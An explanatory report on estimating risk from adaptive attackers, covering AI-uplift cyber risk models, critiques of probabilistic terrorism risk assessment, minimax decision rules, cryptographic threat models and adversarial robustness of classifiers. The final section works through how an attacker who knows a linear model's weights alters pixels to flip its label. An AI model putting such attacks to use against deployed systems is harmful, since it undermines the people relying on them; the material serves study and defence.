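If an estimator gives a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 27, the weighted average is 6. Lowering only the highest value to 9 reduces the average to 3, which halves the estimated risk without changing the most likely value. It would therefore be unwise to conclude from these models that AI makes spies less dangerous.

The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, even though their instructions said it could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues suggest that Claude may have considered how relevant a task was, or may have judged the task's difficulty more accurately than their own ranking. In separate tests, they found that the simulated estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. This agreement shows that the method is not producing random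 numbers, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two groups can agree and both be wrong.

### Limits that the researchers state

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They consider comparisons more useful, for example in deciding which defences to work on first. This fits the claim by Ezell and colleagues that relative judgements are easier. But a regulator who wanted to set a limit in dollars would still need absolute figures.

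Much of the trouble comes from the baseline data. Criminals say little about their failures, victims may keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations, and nobody can report an attack they have not noticed. The data can also go out of date quickly. The ransomware group Cl0p was once known for both encrypting and copying its victims' files, but it increasingly steals files without encrypting them. The researchers expect that they will have to keep revising their models and replace some.

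The models also leave out some of the reactions that matter most in security. They do not account for defenders improving their defences in response to AI, because the researchers expected attackers to adopt AI faster. They also do not link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although Murray and colleagues accept that better odds would probably attract more attackers. If AI doubled the probability of success and the number of attackers doubled as a result, the harm would be four times as great, but a model with a fixed number of attackers would predict only twice the harm. The experts may have allowed for some of this when they estimated the number of attackers, but the model does not require this. Reassessing the probabilities, as Ezell and colleagues recommend, would mean asking the experts again.

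Other omissions could make the estimates too high or too low. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, which would overstate the harm if companies' safeguards worked well. They probably understate the chance of extreme losses, and they do not cover entirely new kinds of attack. The nine scenarios also do not add up to the total risk from cyberattacks, which a company would want to know before releasing a model.

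Because the estimates are numerical, researchers can test some of them. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses do not change, the model is probably wrong. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before experiments that compare people's hacking performance with and without AI. One of their models also predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per gang once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, and they expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. It would still be hard to show that a particular level of AI ability had caused it, because AI systems and patterns of attack are both changing quickly.

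## The case that attackers invalidate fixed estimates

Critics of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for terrorism accept that somebody has to divide the budget, but they object that giving an attack a fixed probability treats the attacker's decision as a chance event. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, raised this objection to the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula. A US National Research Council committee raised it against the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment the same year, and Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, applied it to terrorism in general. Gerald Brown had sat on the committee and Tony Cox had written the 2008 paper, so the three critiques carry less weight than three independent ones would.

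The critics describe three ways a fixed estimate can go wrong. Attackers can move to targets the defender has left unprotected. They can act on information the defender does not have. If they learn the defender's estimate, they can use it to choose an attack, which may make the estimate false or make it come true.

### Decisions modeled as chance events

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. Its analysts ranked 28 biological agents by risk, using an event tree with 18 stages and probabilities from dozens of weapons experts. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) object in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that the experts assessed terrorists' decisions, such as the choice of target, the same way they would assess an earthquake or a reactor failure.

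*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies committee's report, adds that these probabilities did not depend on how much damage each choice would do. If the government bought a vaccine that made anthrax far less deadly, a model like this would estimate fewer deaths from an anthrax attack but would still assume that terrorists chose anthrax as often as before.

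Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the committee, illustrate the danger with the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts using this method would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to aircraft as the weapon. They would have multiplied these by the number of deaths, gotten a very small number, and dismissed the risk.

Multiplying small probabilities is not a mistake in itself, because many unlikely scenarios can add up to a considerable risk. The trouble comes from spreading the probability without regard to damage. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of an attack each year and that attackers have 1,000 possible combinations of target and weapon. One combination would kill 3,000 people, and each of the others would kill three. If attackers chose at random, the expected number of deaths would be

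0.1 × (0.001 × 3,000 + 0.999 × 3) ≈ 0.6 a year

If attackers always chose the deadliest combination, the expected number of deaths would be 0.1 × 3,000 = 300 a year. That is 500 times as many, although the probability of an attack is the same in both cases.

The committee recommended that DHS stop basing decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) also reports some faults unrelated to attackers, including mathematical and statistical mistakes that corrupted the results. DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions.

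### Moving to a weaker target

The committee warned that terrorists may respond to a security measure by turning to something more vulnerable. If airports make hijacking difficult, terrorists may bomb a plane instead. If large cities improve their security, terrorists may attack less protected areas.

The committee's main example of a weak link is the destruction of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. Terrorists checked in a bag containing a bomb in Malta, on an airline with minimal security. The bag changed planes at Frankfurt and Heathrow, but neither airport inspected it, because each assumed that staff in Malta had. Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues (2018) note in *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* that, besides changing targets, attackers can change tactics, hide from a defence, avoid it while keeping the same target, attack it directly or put up with its effects.

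Displacement can reverse a decision. Suppose that a successful attack on the town's fuel depot would cost £40 million, as much as one on the chemical store, rather than £20 million. The expected loss without guards is then £400,000 a year at the store and £200,000 at the depot. If guards at the store sent every attacker to the depot, the yearly chance of an attack there would rise from 1% to 3%, and the total would be

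0.03 × 0.5 × £40,000,000 = £600,000 a year

This is the same as before, so the guards would save nothing. An analyst who kept the old attack probabilities would still estimate that they save £240,000. Even with the milder shift that the advisers expected, the guards would save only £120,000, so the flood barrier, which saves £150,000, would now be the better buy.

### Choosing the right day

One of the faults that Cox found in the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula is that it does not adjust for correlations among its terms. Suppose that an attack on the store has a 40% chance of success on most days, but a 90% chance on the one day in five when the site is short of staff. The average is 50%, the figure that the council's advisers used. An attacker who watches the site can wait for a day when it is short of staff. If the chance of an attack in a given year is still 2%, the expected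 loss is

0.02 × 0.9 × £40,000,000 = £720,000 a year

rather than £400,000.

Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only when the probability of success reaches some threshold. A more patient attacker sets a higher threshold, waits longer and succeeds more often. Brown and Cox conclude that the probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs" has no definite value until someone specifies how the attacker decides when to act.

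The formula still gives the right answer for the store if the analyst sets the middle term to 90%, the probability that this attacker succeeds if he attacks. The mistake is to measure vulnerability on an average day. Engineers can usually measure backup pumps that way safely, because a cooling pipe is no more likely to break when the pumps are out of order.

### Two plots

Brown and Cox's main example concerns an attacker who can afford only one of two plots, A or B. Both sides know that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. The attacker wants only to succeed and does not care how many people die, so he picks the plot with the better chance. The defender can prepare heavily for one plot or lightly for both, for example by improving early warning and damage control in one port city or in two. These measures reduce the number of deaths but not the attacker's chance of success:

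| Defence | Deaths if A succeeds | Deaths if B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Defend A heavily | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Defend B heavily | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Defend both lightly | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Since the attacker cares only about success, none of these defences will make him switch plots. The example therefore covers only information, not displacement.

A conventional analyst reasons that the attacker will choose B, because 60% is more than 30%, and so sets the probability of attack at 0 for A and 1 for B. Defending B heavily would then save 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, and defending both lightly would save 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000, so the analyst recommends defending B heavily.

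Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, but cannot do the same for A. There is a 60% chance that he learns B will work, in which case he carries it out and succeeds. There is a 40% chance that he learns B will fail, in which case he tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected savings are:

Defend B heavily: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives

Defend both lightly: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives

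Splitting the defence now saves 36,000 more lives. B succeeds 60% of the time with or without the attacker's research. But when B would have failed, he now tries A instead, which adds a 12% chance of a successful attack against which a defender prepared only for B would have no protection. If B were heavily defended, the conventional analyst would expect 60,000 deaths, but the true expectation would be 180,000.

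Brown and Cox list three pairs of attack probabilities, depending on what the attacker can learn:

| What the attacker can learn | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Lives saved by defending B heavily | Lives saved by defending both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 0 | 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

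Research affects the defender's choice only if it could change the attacker's choice between A and B. If the only possible findings put B's chance of success at 40% or 80%, and A's at 25% or 35%, the attacker would prefer B in every case and the conventional recommendation would be correct.

When the attacker can learn about both plots, Brown and Cox assume that he chooses A whenever it will work. He chooses B if A will fail and B will work, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Neither plot will work 28% of the time, and then he gives up. Brown and Cox say the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can learn about both plots, because only then might there be no attack. By their own figures, however, the attacker would kill more people on average in this case than if he could learn nothing (720,000 rather than 600,000, with no defences), because an informed attacker never wastes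 his one attempt on a plot that will fail.

A defender who does not know what the attacker can learn has no single correct pair of probabilities to use. Brown and Cox recommend hedging against every pair the defender cannot rule out.

### Records that mislead the defender

Historical data can mislead the defender too. Brown and Cox made up records of 2,111 attacks, some by well-trained elite members of a group and the rest by ordinary members:

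| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Elite and ordinary attackers each succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. But the defender has only the combined figures, which make type A look about four times as likely to succeed. Elite attackers carried out 1,000 of the 1,100 type A attacks and only 11 of the type B ones, so the 46% success rate for A mostly reflects their skill. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

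Suppose the defender trusts the combined figures and strengthens the defences against A, so that every attacker switches to B. The defender would expect the success rate to fall to about 11%. But if each group kept its own success rate for B, the elite members would succeed in about 919 of their 1,011 attacks and the ordinary members in 110 of their 1,100. The overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%.

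Simpson's paradox can also occur in accident records. A better make of pump may have a worse record if plants use it mainly in harsh conditions, but engineers can correct for this by recording the conditions. The correction is harder with attackers, because they know how skilled they are and the defender may not. A new defence can also change which attackers attempt which attack.

The elite attackers in this example chose A in 1,000 of 1,011 cases, which is a little odd because they succeeded with B 91% of the time. Brown and Cox allow for costs and local opportunities, so perhaps elite attackers tried B only when conditions were unusually good. If so, their success rate with B would fall once they used it routinely, and the defender could not safely predict the effect of new defences even from the separate figures for each group.

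### Estimates that attackers can read

In another of Brown and Cox's examples, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to succeed. He carries out the third, so the attack the experts consider most likely never happens, whatever order they choose.

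A different attacker has little idea which attacks would work, so he tries whichever one the defender's experts consider most likely to succeed. Their top choice is always the attack that happens, but a random ranking would predict his choice just as well, because he would follow that too. The experts could give the same estimates in both examples and be right about this attacker but wrong about the other.

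Both examples require the attacker to know the estimate, so secrecy would remove much of the problem. A defender who knew that the attacker always chose the middle of the list could also publish one ranking and privately predict the choice correctly. But attackers can learn a lot without reading the assessment, by observing defences or guessing that a government will protect what it values most. The National Academies committee assumed that strategic investments were too large to hide, and noted that anyone could quickly learn about some of the department's efforts online.

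Publicity can sometimes help the defender. Brown and Cox point out that credible information about countermeasures may deter an attack.

### The reply and the response

Supporters of PRA answered these criticisms several times. In *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009) responded to Parnell and colleagues by pointing to PRA's more than 30 years of use in fields such as industrial safety and medicine. In 2010, Ezell and colleagues suggested game theory as one tool that might help with terrorists who adapt to defences.

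The advice to reassess the probabilities whenever the defences change is a good answer to displacement if analysts follow it before the defender spends the money. If the town council waits until attackers have moved to the depot, it will have better probabilities but will already have paid for the guards.

The advice is less helpful with the two plots, where the attacker's choice depends on what he discovers and changing the defences does not affect that choice. The analyst has to include the attacker's research from the start.

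Ezell and Collins (2011) replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that analysts already do something like this. Brown and Cox quote them as calling it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when assessing the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot do this when terrorists know more than the analysts do.

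This answer is too strong for the two-plot example. The defender does not know whether B will work, but can still calculate a 60% chance that the attacker will choose B and a 40% chance that he will choose A. To calculate this, the defender only needs to know what the attacker can find out. The answer is more convincing for the historical records, where the defender may not know that there are both elite and ordinary attackers.

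Ezell and Collins also complained that Brown and Cox had used "simple toy examples" without proving that their methods would work on a realistic scale. Brown and Cox replied that one small example is enough to disprove a general claim. One example does disprove the claim that the formula always ranks defences correctly. But Ezell and colleagues had claimed only that expected consequences are "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. An indicator can be useful even if it sometimes fails, and invented examples cannot show how often this one fails in practice.

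The two sides also disagreed about how well experts predict. Brown and Cox had claimed, citing a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, that expert probabilities for the actions of other nations, combatants and political leaders tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell and Collins rejected this and pointed to a crisis-warning project at DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had set standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision.

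Brown and Cox replied with an evaluation of that project, which found that very simple models could nearly meet these standards by relying on what happened in the previous period. Suppose that 20 countries out of 100 are in conflict, and that over the next year two conflicts end and two begin. A forecast of no change is correct for 96 countries but misses all four changes. This is a good reason to distrust a high accuracy score. However, neither the project nor Tetlock's work directly measured how well intelligence analysts predict terrorist attacks.

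Brown and Cox's examples show that probabilities can lead to bad decisions when analysts leave out how the attacker decides. Their own analysis uses ordinary probabilities to show that splitting the defence saves more lives, so the examples are not evidence against all use of probabilities. Brown and Cox also say that expert judgement as such is not at fault, and that analysts can model what an attacker may learn. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, by Rios and Rios Insua, explores a framework for decisions that involve both intelligent opponents and uncertain outcomes.

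Other critics also kept parts of the older method. Newswise (2009) reports that Parnell and two colleagues at West Point thought it inappropriate to treat an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards, but still saw an important role for PRA in assessing attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called it "philosophically suitable" to break risk down into a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. This is a limited endorsement, because a function of three quantities does not have to be their product, and one quantity may depend on the others. The review also cited Cox's paper in warning that the pitfalls of risk analysis tools are sometimes minor but might at other times invalidate the results.

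Models of the attacker's decision can be wrong too. Mass Transit's *In the Opponent’s Shoes* describes work by Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, who object that current models assume terrorists only want to do as much damage as possible, have stable preferences and judge their chances objectively. The attacker in the two-plot example cares only about success. If he instead wanted to kill as many people as possible, and could see that the defender had prepared heavily for B, he would expect to kill 300,000 people with A and 60,000 with B. He would then choose A even without doing any research.

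## The case for minimising the worst loss

A defender who does not know what an attacker wants or has found out can still work out the most damage the attacker could do against each defence. Under the minimax rule, the defender then chooses the defence for which this maximum is smallest, without having to estimate which attack is most likely.

### Von Neumann's theorem

The mathematics behind the rule comes from John von Neumann's *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games", 1928). His theorem covers zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

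Suppose a town has one patrol, which it can send each night to a chemical store or a fuel depot. The patrol stops any attack on the site it is guarding. An attack on the other site succeeds and costs £40 million at the store or £20 million at the depot. The attacker wants to cause the largest loss he can, and he must choose a site without seeing where the patrol is.

If the patrol always guards the store, the attacker will learn to go to the depot and the town will lose £20 million. If it always guards the depot, the town will lose £40 million. The town can do better with a mixed strategy, which selects each option with a fixed probability. If the patrol guards the store with probability q, the expected losses are

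Attack on the store: (1 − q) × £40 million

Attack on the depot: q × £20 million

The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which happens at q = 2/3. The expected loss is then about £13.3 million wherever the attacker goes. The attacker can use a mixed strategy too. If he attacks the store with probability 1/3 and the depot with probability 2/3, the expected loss is £13.3 million wherever the patrol goes.

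It is no coincidence that the two figures match. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* gives the general result: in any zero-sum game between two players with finitely many options, the lowest ceiling that one player can put on expected losses equals the highest floor that the other can put under expected gains. If d is a mixed strategy for the defender and a is one for the attacker,

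min over d of [ max over a of E[L(d, a)] ] = max over a of [ min over d of E[L(d, a)] ]

On the left, the attacker knows the defender's probabilities and responds to them, while on the right the defender knows the attacker's. Since the two sides are equal, a player using the best mixed strategy is no worse off if the other player learns the probabilities. The defender still has to keep the outcome of each night's draw secret, because an attacker who could see where the patrol was would always go to the other site, and the expected loss would double to £26.7 million.

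Von Neumann published a completely different proof of the minimax theorem in 1944, in the first coherent book on game theory. Kjeldsen (2001) argues in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* that in 1928 von Neumann did not yet think of the theorem as belonging to the theory of linear inequalities. That connection lets a computer find the best mixed strategy by linear programming, a standard method for problems with many linear constraints.

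The left side of the equation gives the defender a guarantee. Suppose that a defence has an expected loss of at most V against every attack in the threat model, and that the attacker chooses the attacks with probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on. The overall expected loss is

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … ≤ V

because a weighted average cannot be larger than the largest number in it. This is true whatever the attacker's probabilities are, and they can change every day. The attacker does not have to be clever or want to harm the defender as much as possible. Von Neumann's equation needs a zero-sum game, but the guarantee does not.

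### Wald's game against Nature

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, applied the same mathematics to problems with no attacker. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) includes the example of an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods after checking a sample. The right decision depends on how much of the batch is defective, which the inspector does not know.

Wald thought that if the inspector knew how probable each proportion was, the best rule would be the one with the lowest average risk, which he called a Bayes solution. But he believed that in many problems these probabilities do not exist or are unknown. In those cases, he thought it generally reasonable to use a minimax solution, the rule whose largest risk, over all the distributions that might be true, is smallest.

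Wald described the problem as a game in which an imaginary player called Nature chooses the true distribution and the experimenter chooses a rule. He admitted that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the experimenter's risk, but thought it was perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if Nature did. This is a rather weak argument for pessimism about a batch of goods, but a much stronger one in security, where the other player often does want to cause harm. Minimax therefore arguably suits problems involving attackers better than the problems Wald was trying to solve.

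Wald also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution is the Bayes solution for what he called the least favorable distribution, the one that leaves the highest average risk even after the experimenter's best response. In the patrol game, this distribution gives the store a 1/3 chance of attack and the depot a 2/3 chance. A town that uses minimax can therefore defend its choice in terms of probabilities, but it gets them by working out what would hurt it most, while an analyst using probabilistic risk assessment gets them from evidence about attackers.

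### The two plots with a more harmful attacker

The attacker in the two-plot example from Brown and Cox cared only about succeeding. Suppose instead that he wants to kill as many people as possible, and that he knows each plot's chance of success (30% for A and 60% for B) but cannot find out in advance whether either will work. Brown and Cox did not solve this version, so the results below are a new calculation from their figures:

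| Defence | Expected deaths from A | Expected deaths from B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend A heavily | 0.3 × 100,000 = 30,000 | 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Defend B heavily | 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000 | 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Defend both lightly | 0.3 × 200,000 = 60,000 | 0.6 × 200,000 = 120,000 | 120,000 |

The minimax choice is to defend both plots lightly, which limits expected deaths to 120,000. The defender can lower this a little by choosing at random. If the defender splits the defence with probability p and otherwise defends B heavily, the expected deaths are

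Plot A: 60,000p + 300,000(1 − p)

Plot B: 120,000p + 60,000(1 − p)

These are equal, at 108,000, when p = 0.8. The defender cannot get below this figure, because an attacker who chooses A with probability 20% and B with probability 80% can expect to kill at least 108,000 people against any of the three defences.

The improvement depends on secrecy. The attacker may know that the odds are 80 to 20, but he must not know which defence the defender drew. If he could see the preparations, he would respond with B to a split defence and with A to a heavy defence of B, and the expected number of deaths would be

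0.8 × 120,000 + 0.2 × 300,000 = 156,000

A defender who cannot hide the preparations should therefore always split the defence.

The guarantee also holds only if the attacker can do no more than the threat model allows. Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether each plot will work. If the defender splits the defence, there is a 72% chance that at least one plot will work, so expected deaths would be 0.72 × 200,000 = 144,000, above the limit of 120,000. The random strategy would be worse, at about 184,000. The defender can add this ability to the threat model and recalculate the maximum. Splitting the defence is still the best choice, but the guarantee is weaker.

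### Concentrating or spreading protection

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared how a defender should divide a limited budget among several sites when the danger is random and when it comes from an adversary. The best policy was to concentrate on the sites where the money had the greatest effect if the danger was random, and to spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites if it came from an adversary. Neither policy matched the common practice of allocating money proportionally.

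The model in Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, includes a formula for the adversarial case. Let bᵢ be the expected damage from an attack on site i when it has no protection, and let aᵢ be the reduction in damage from each unit of protection. The defender chooses a level of damage θ and gives site i

(bᵢ − θ) ÷ aᵢ units

if bᵢ is greater than θ, and nothing otherwise. The right θ is the one at which these amounts use up the whole budget.

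Suppose that a company owns a port, a refinery and a power station. A fire or an attack would cost £30 million at the port, £24 million at the refinery and £21 million at the power station. The company has 24 units of protection, each of which reduces the loss at one site by £1 million. When a fire breaks out, there is a 20% chance that it is at the port, a 50% chance that it is at the refinery and a 30% chance that it is at the power station.

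A unit of protection saves an average of £500,000 per fire at the refinery, which is more than at either of the other sites, so a company worried only about fires should put all 24 units there. Against an attacker, θ has to satisfy

(30 − θ) + (24 − θ) + (21 − θ) = 24

which gives θ = 17. The company should put 13 units at the port, seven at the refinery and four at the power station:

| Allocation | Average loss from a fire | Loss if an attacker chooses the site |
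|---|---|---|
| All at the refinery | £12.3 million | £30 million |
| In proportion to the possible loss | £16.5 million | £20.4 million |
| Equal remaining losses | £17 million | £17 million |

When the remaining losses are equal, an attacker can do no more damage at one site than another, so the company could publish its allocation without increasing the worst loss. The two-plot defender gained from secrecy because it had only three defences to choose from. The company can divide its protection in any proportion, and each unit has the same effect until the site is fully protected, so choosing an allocation at random would not help.

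The 2012 paper also considers defenders whose budgets grow over time. With only one type of protection, the defender never has to remove protection from a site when the budget grows, but with two types this can be necessary. In one example, a defender has one unit of the first type and puts it at the more valuable of two sites. Two units of the second type then arrive. If the original unit stays where it is, the lowest achievable worst loss is 0.68, but moving it to the other site reduces this to 0.4.

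### How cryptographers limit the attacker

Cryptographers have been unusually successful at writing threat models for worst-case reasoning. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle and treat only the key as secret, so they do not have to guess which other details have leaked. The defender draws the key at random and so knows its probability distribution exactly. An attacker cannot change that distribution in the way they can change the probability of an attack on a fuel depot.

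Cryptographers must also assume a limit on the attacker's computing power, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. The one-time pad is an exception. Claude Shannon proved it secure even against unlimited computing power, but it needs a fresh random key as long as the message. Most ciphers use a short key and rely on the assumed limit. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. An attacker who tried a trillion keys every second for a billion years would have about a one in 11 billion chance of finding the right one.

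A large number of keys does not make a cipher secure, because there may be a better attack than guessing. In the early 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali helped to introduce definitions that cover every method of attack. In a common version, the attacker writes two messages of the same length. The defender tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and shows the attacker the result. The attacker then says which message it was. He can be right half the time by guessing, so the definition requires that

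max over attackers using at most t steps of | P(correct answer) − 1/2 | ≤ ε

where t is the computing limit and ε is a very small number. The probability comes from the defender's coin and key and from any random choices the attacker makes. The maximum covers all the programs an attacker could run within the limit, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

The German Enigma machine of the Second World War would fail this test despite having more than 100 quintillion possible settings, because its wiring meant that it never encrypted a letter as itself. An attacker could submit one message of 100 As and another of 100 Bs, then rule out whichever message's letter appeared in the encrypted text. If all the other letters came up equally often, the attacker would know for certain which message had been encrypted about 98% of the time.

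Nobody can test every possible program, so cryptographers usually prove security by reduction. They show that any program that breaks the cipher could, with a little extra computation, also solve a mathematical problem such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. If no program can solve that problem within a given limit on computation, no program can break the cipher within roughly the same limit. The proof still assumes that the problem is hard, but mathematicians can study that single assumption for decades, and the proof covers attacks nobody has thought of.

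Even so, the proof applies only to attackers who fit the definition. The definition assumes that the computer does its arithmetic correctly, so an attacker who exploited a multiplication error in a processor could break RSA without finding a fast way to factor large numbers.

### When an unlikely outcome decides everything

Many decision theorists object that minimax lets a single improbable outcome determine the whole decision. Suppose that a town is considering £30 million of building work that would reduce the damage from an extreme earthquake by £40 million:

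| Choice | Total cost without an earthquake | Total cost with an earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | £1,000 million |
| Strengthen buildings | £30 million | £990 million |

Minimax selects the building work because it reduces the worst loss from £1,000 million to £990 million. It would do so even if the chance of an earthquake were one in a million. The work reduces the average loss only if that chance is above 75%.

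In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested applying minimax to regret instead of loss. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost in the same circumstances. If the town does nothing, its largest regret is £10 million, which occurs if there is an earthquake. If it strengthens the buildings, its largest regret is £30 million, which occurs if there isn't one. Under Savage's rule, the town should therefore do nothing. The rule works better here than ordinary minimax, although it still doesn't account for how likely an earthquake is. In the two-plot example, splitting the defence is better than concentrating it on one plot under both rules.

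The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, thought that judging choices by their worst outcomes led to absurd decisions. He was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people would use such a rule to design a just society if they did not know their own place in it. Harsanyi gave the example of someone choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash, so someone following the rule would stay in New York however small the chance of a crash.

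Wald's reasoning would not lead to this conclusion, because he recommended minimax when probabilities were missing or unknown, and airlines have good records of crashes. But Harsanyi's example does show why using minimax is unwise against ordinary accidents with reliable statistics.

Supporters of worst-case analysis reply that an outcome's low probability should not reassure a defender when an attacker can choose that outcome. A passenger's decision to fly does not make the plane more likely to crash. But if an enemy knew which flight the passenger had booked and could sabotage it, the airline's accident record would be little help in estimating the danger. The reply is sound, but it applies only to what the attacker can choose. In the two-plot example, the attacker chooses the plot, but luck still determines whether it succeeds. The calculation therefore takes the maximum over plots and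 the average over success and failure. Assuming that every plot would succeed would treat luck as something the attacker controls.

Minimax also assumes that an attack will happen. If the chance that the attacker will try either plot is only 2%, whatever the defence, all the expected losses fall by the same proportion and their order stays the same. A defender can therefore use minimax to divide a fixed security budget without estimating the chance of an attack, but would need that estimate to decide whether to spend some of the money on flood barriers instead.

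How many extra deaths the pessimism causes depends on how much the defender knows about the attacker. Defending B heavily leads to fewer expected deaths than splitting the defence whenever the chance that the attacker will choose A is below 20%. If he is certain to choose B, splitting leads to 60,000 more deaths on average. If the defender concentrates on B and the attacker responds by choosing A, 180,000 more people die than in the worst case under a split defence. To justify concentrating on B, the defender needs evidence that the chance of A will stay below 20% after the attacker has had an opportunity to see the defences.

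## Worst-case objectives in machine learning

Developers of machine-learning systems must choose between minimizing the average loss and minimizing the largest loss, as Wald's inspector did with a batch of goods. They usually train a model to make its average loss small, which works well against ordinary errors but can leave the model open to anyone who alters its inputs on purpose. Much of the research on this problem uses image classifiers, because it is fairly easy to state how far an attacker may alter a picture and to count the resulting mistakes.

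### From average loss to robust loss

A classifier assigns each input to a class, such as "cat" or "dog". Its answers depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which are written together as θ. For an image x with the correct label y, the loss L(θ, x, y) is small if the classifier gives y a high probability and large if it gives y a low one. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss over natural images:

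min over θ of E[L(θ, x, y)]

This formula assumes the images come from a fixed distribution. A mistake that occurs only on rare images adds almost nothing to the average, so training does little to remove it, however useful it might be to an attacker.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added the attacker to the formula. If S is the set of alterations the attacker may make and δ is one of them, the robust objective is

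min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker, inside the brackets, sees an image and makes the most damaging alteration in S. The developer, outside the brackets, chooses the parameters that make these losses small on average. Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this kind back to Wald. In a common version of S, the attacker may change every colour value in the image by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The picture usually looks the same to people afterwards, so the correct label does not change. Choosing a realistic S is still a hard problem.

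The robust objective is less pessimistic than minimax. It takes the maximum over alterations, but it still averages over natural images. The three possible measures always come in this order:

E[L(x)] ≤ E[max over δ of L(x + δ)] ≤ max over x and δ of L(x + δ)

The robust objective, which lies between the average loss and the largest loss, suits an attacker who has to work with a given image. Someone trying to fool a face scanner, for example, has one face and can only alter how it looks. But a spammer can write a thousand messages and send the one that gets through, so the largest loss better measures what he can do.

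### Ten thousand small changes

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny alterations can fool a classifier that copes well with random noise. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose that a linear model examines a black-and-white photo of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The model answers "cat" if the total score is above zero, and a certain photo of a cat scores 1. Now change the brightness of every pixel by 0.05, up or down. Each change moves the score by

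0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

in one direction or the other. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift in the score grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

√10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05

To change the answer, the noise would have to lower the score by 1, which is 20 times the typical shift. The chance of this is less than one in 10⁸⁶, so testers who tried random noise on the photo would almost certainly never see a mistake, however many times they repeated the test.

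An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way:

10,000 × 0.0005 = 5

The score falls from 1 to −4, and the model no longer classifies the image as a cat. Changing each pixel by slightly more than 0.01, rather than 0.05, would have been enough. An attacker who didn't know the weights but could see the score could learn the sign of every weight in about 10,000 attempts by changing one pixel at a time.

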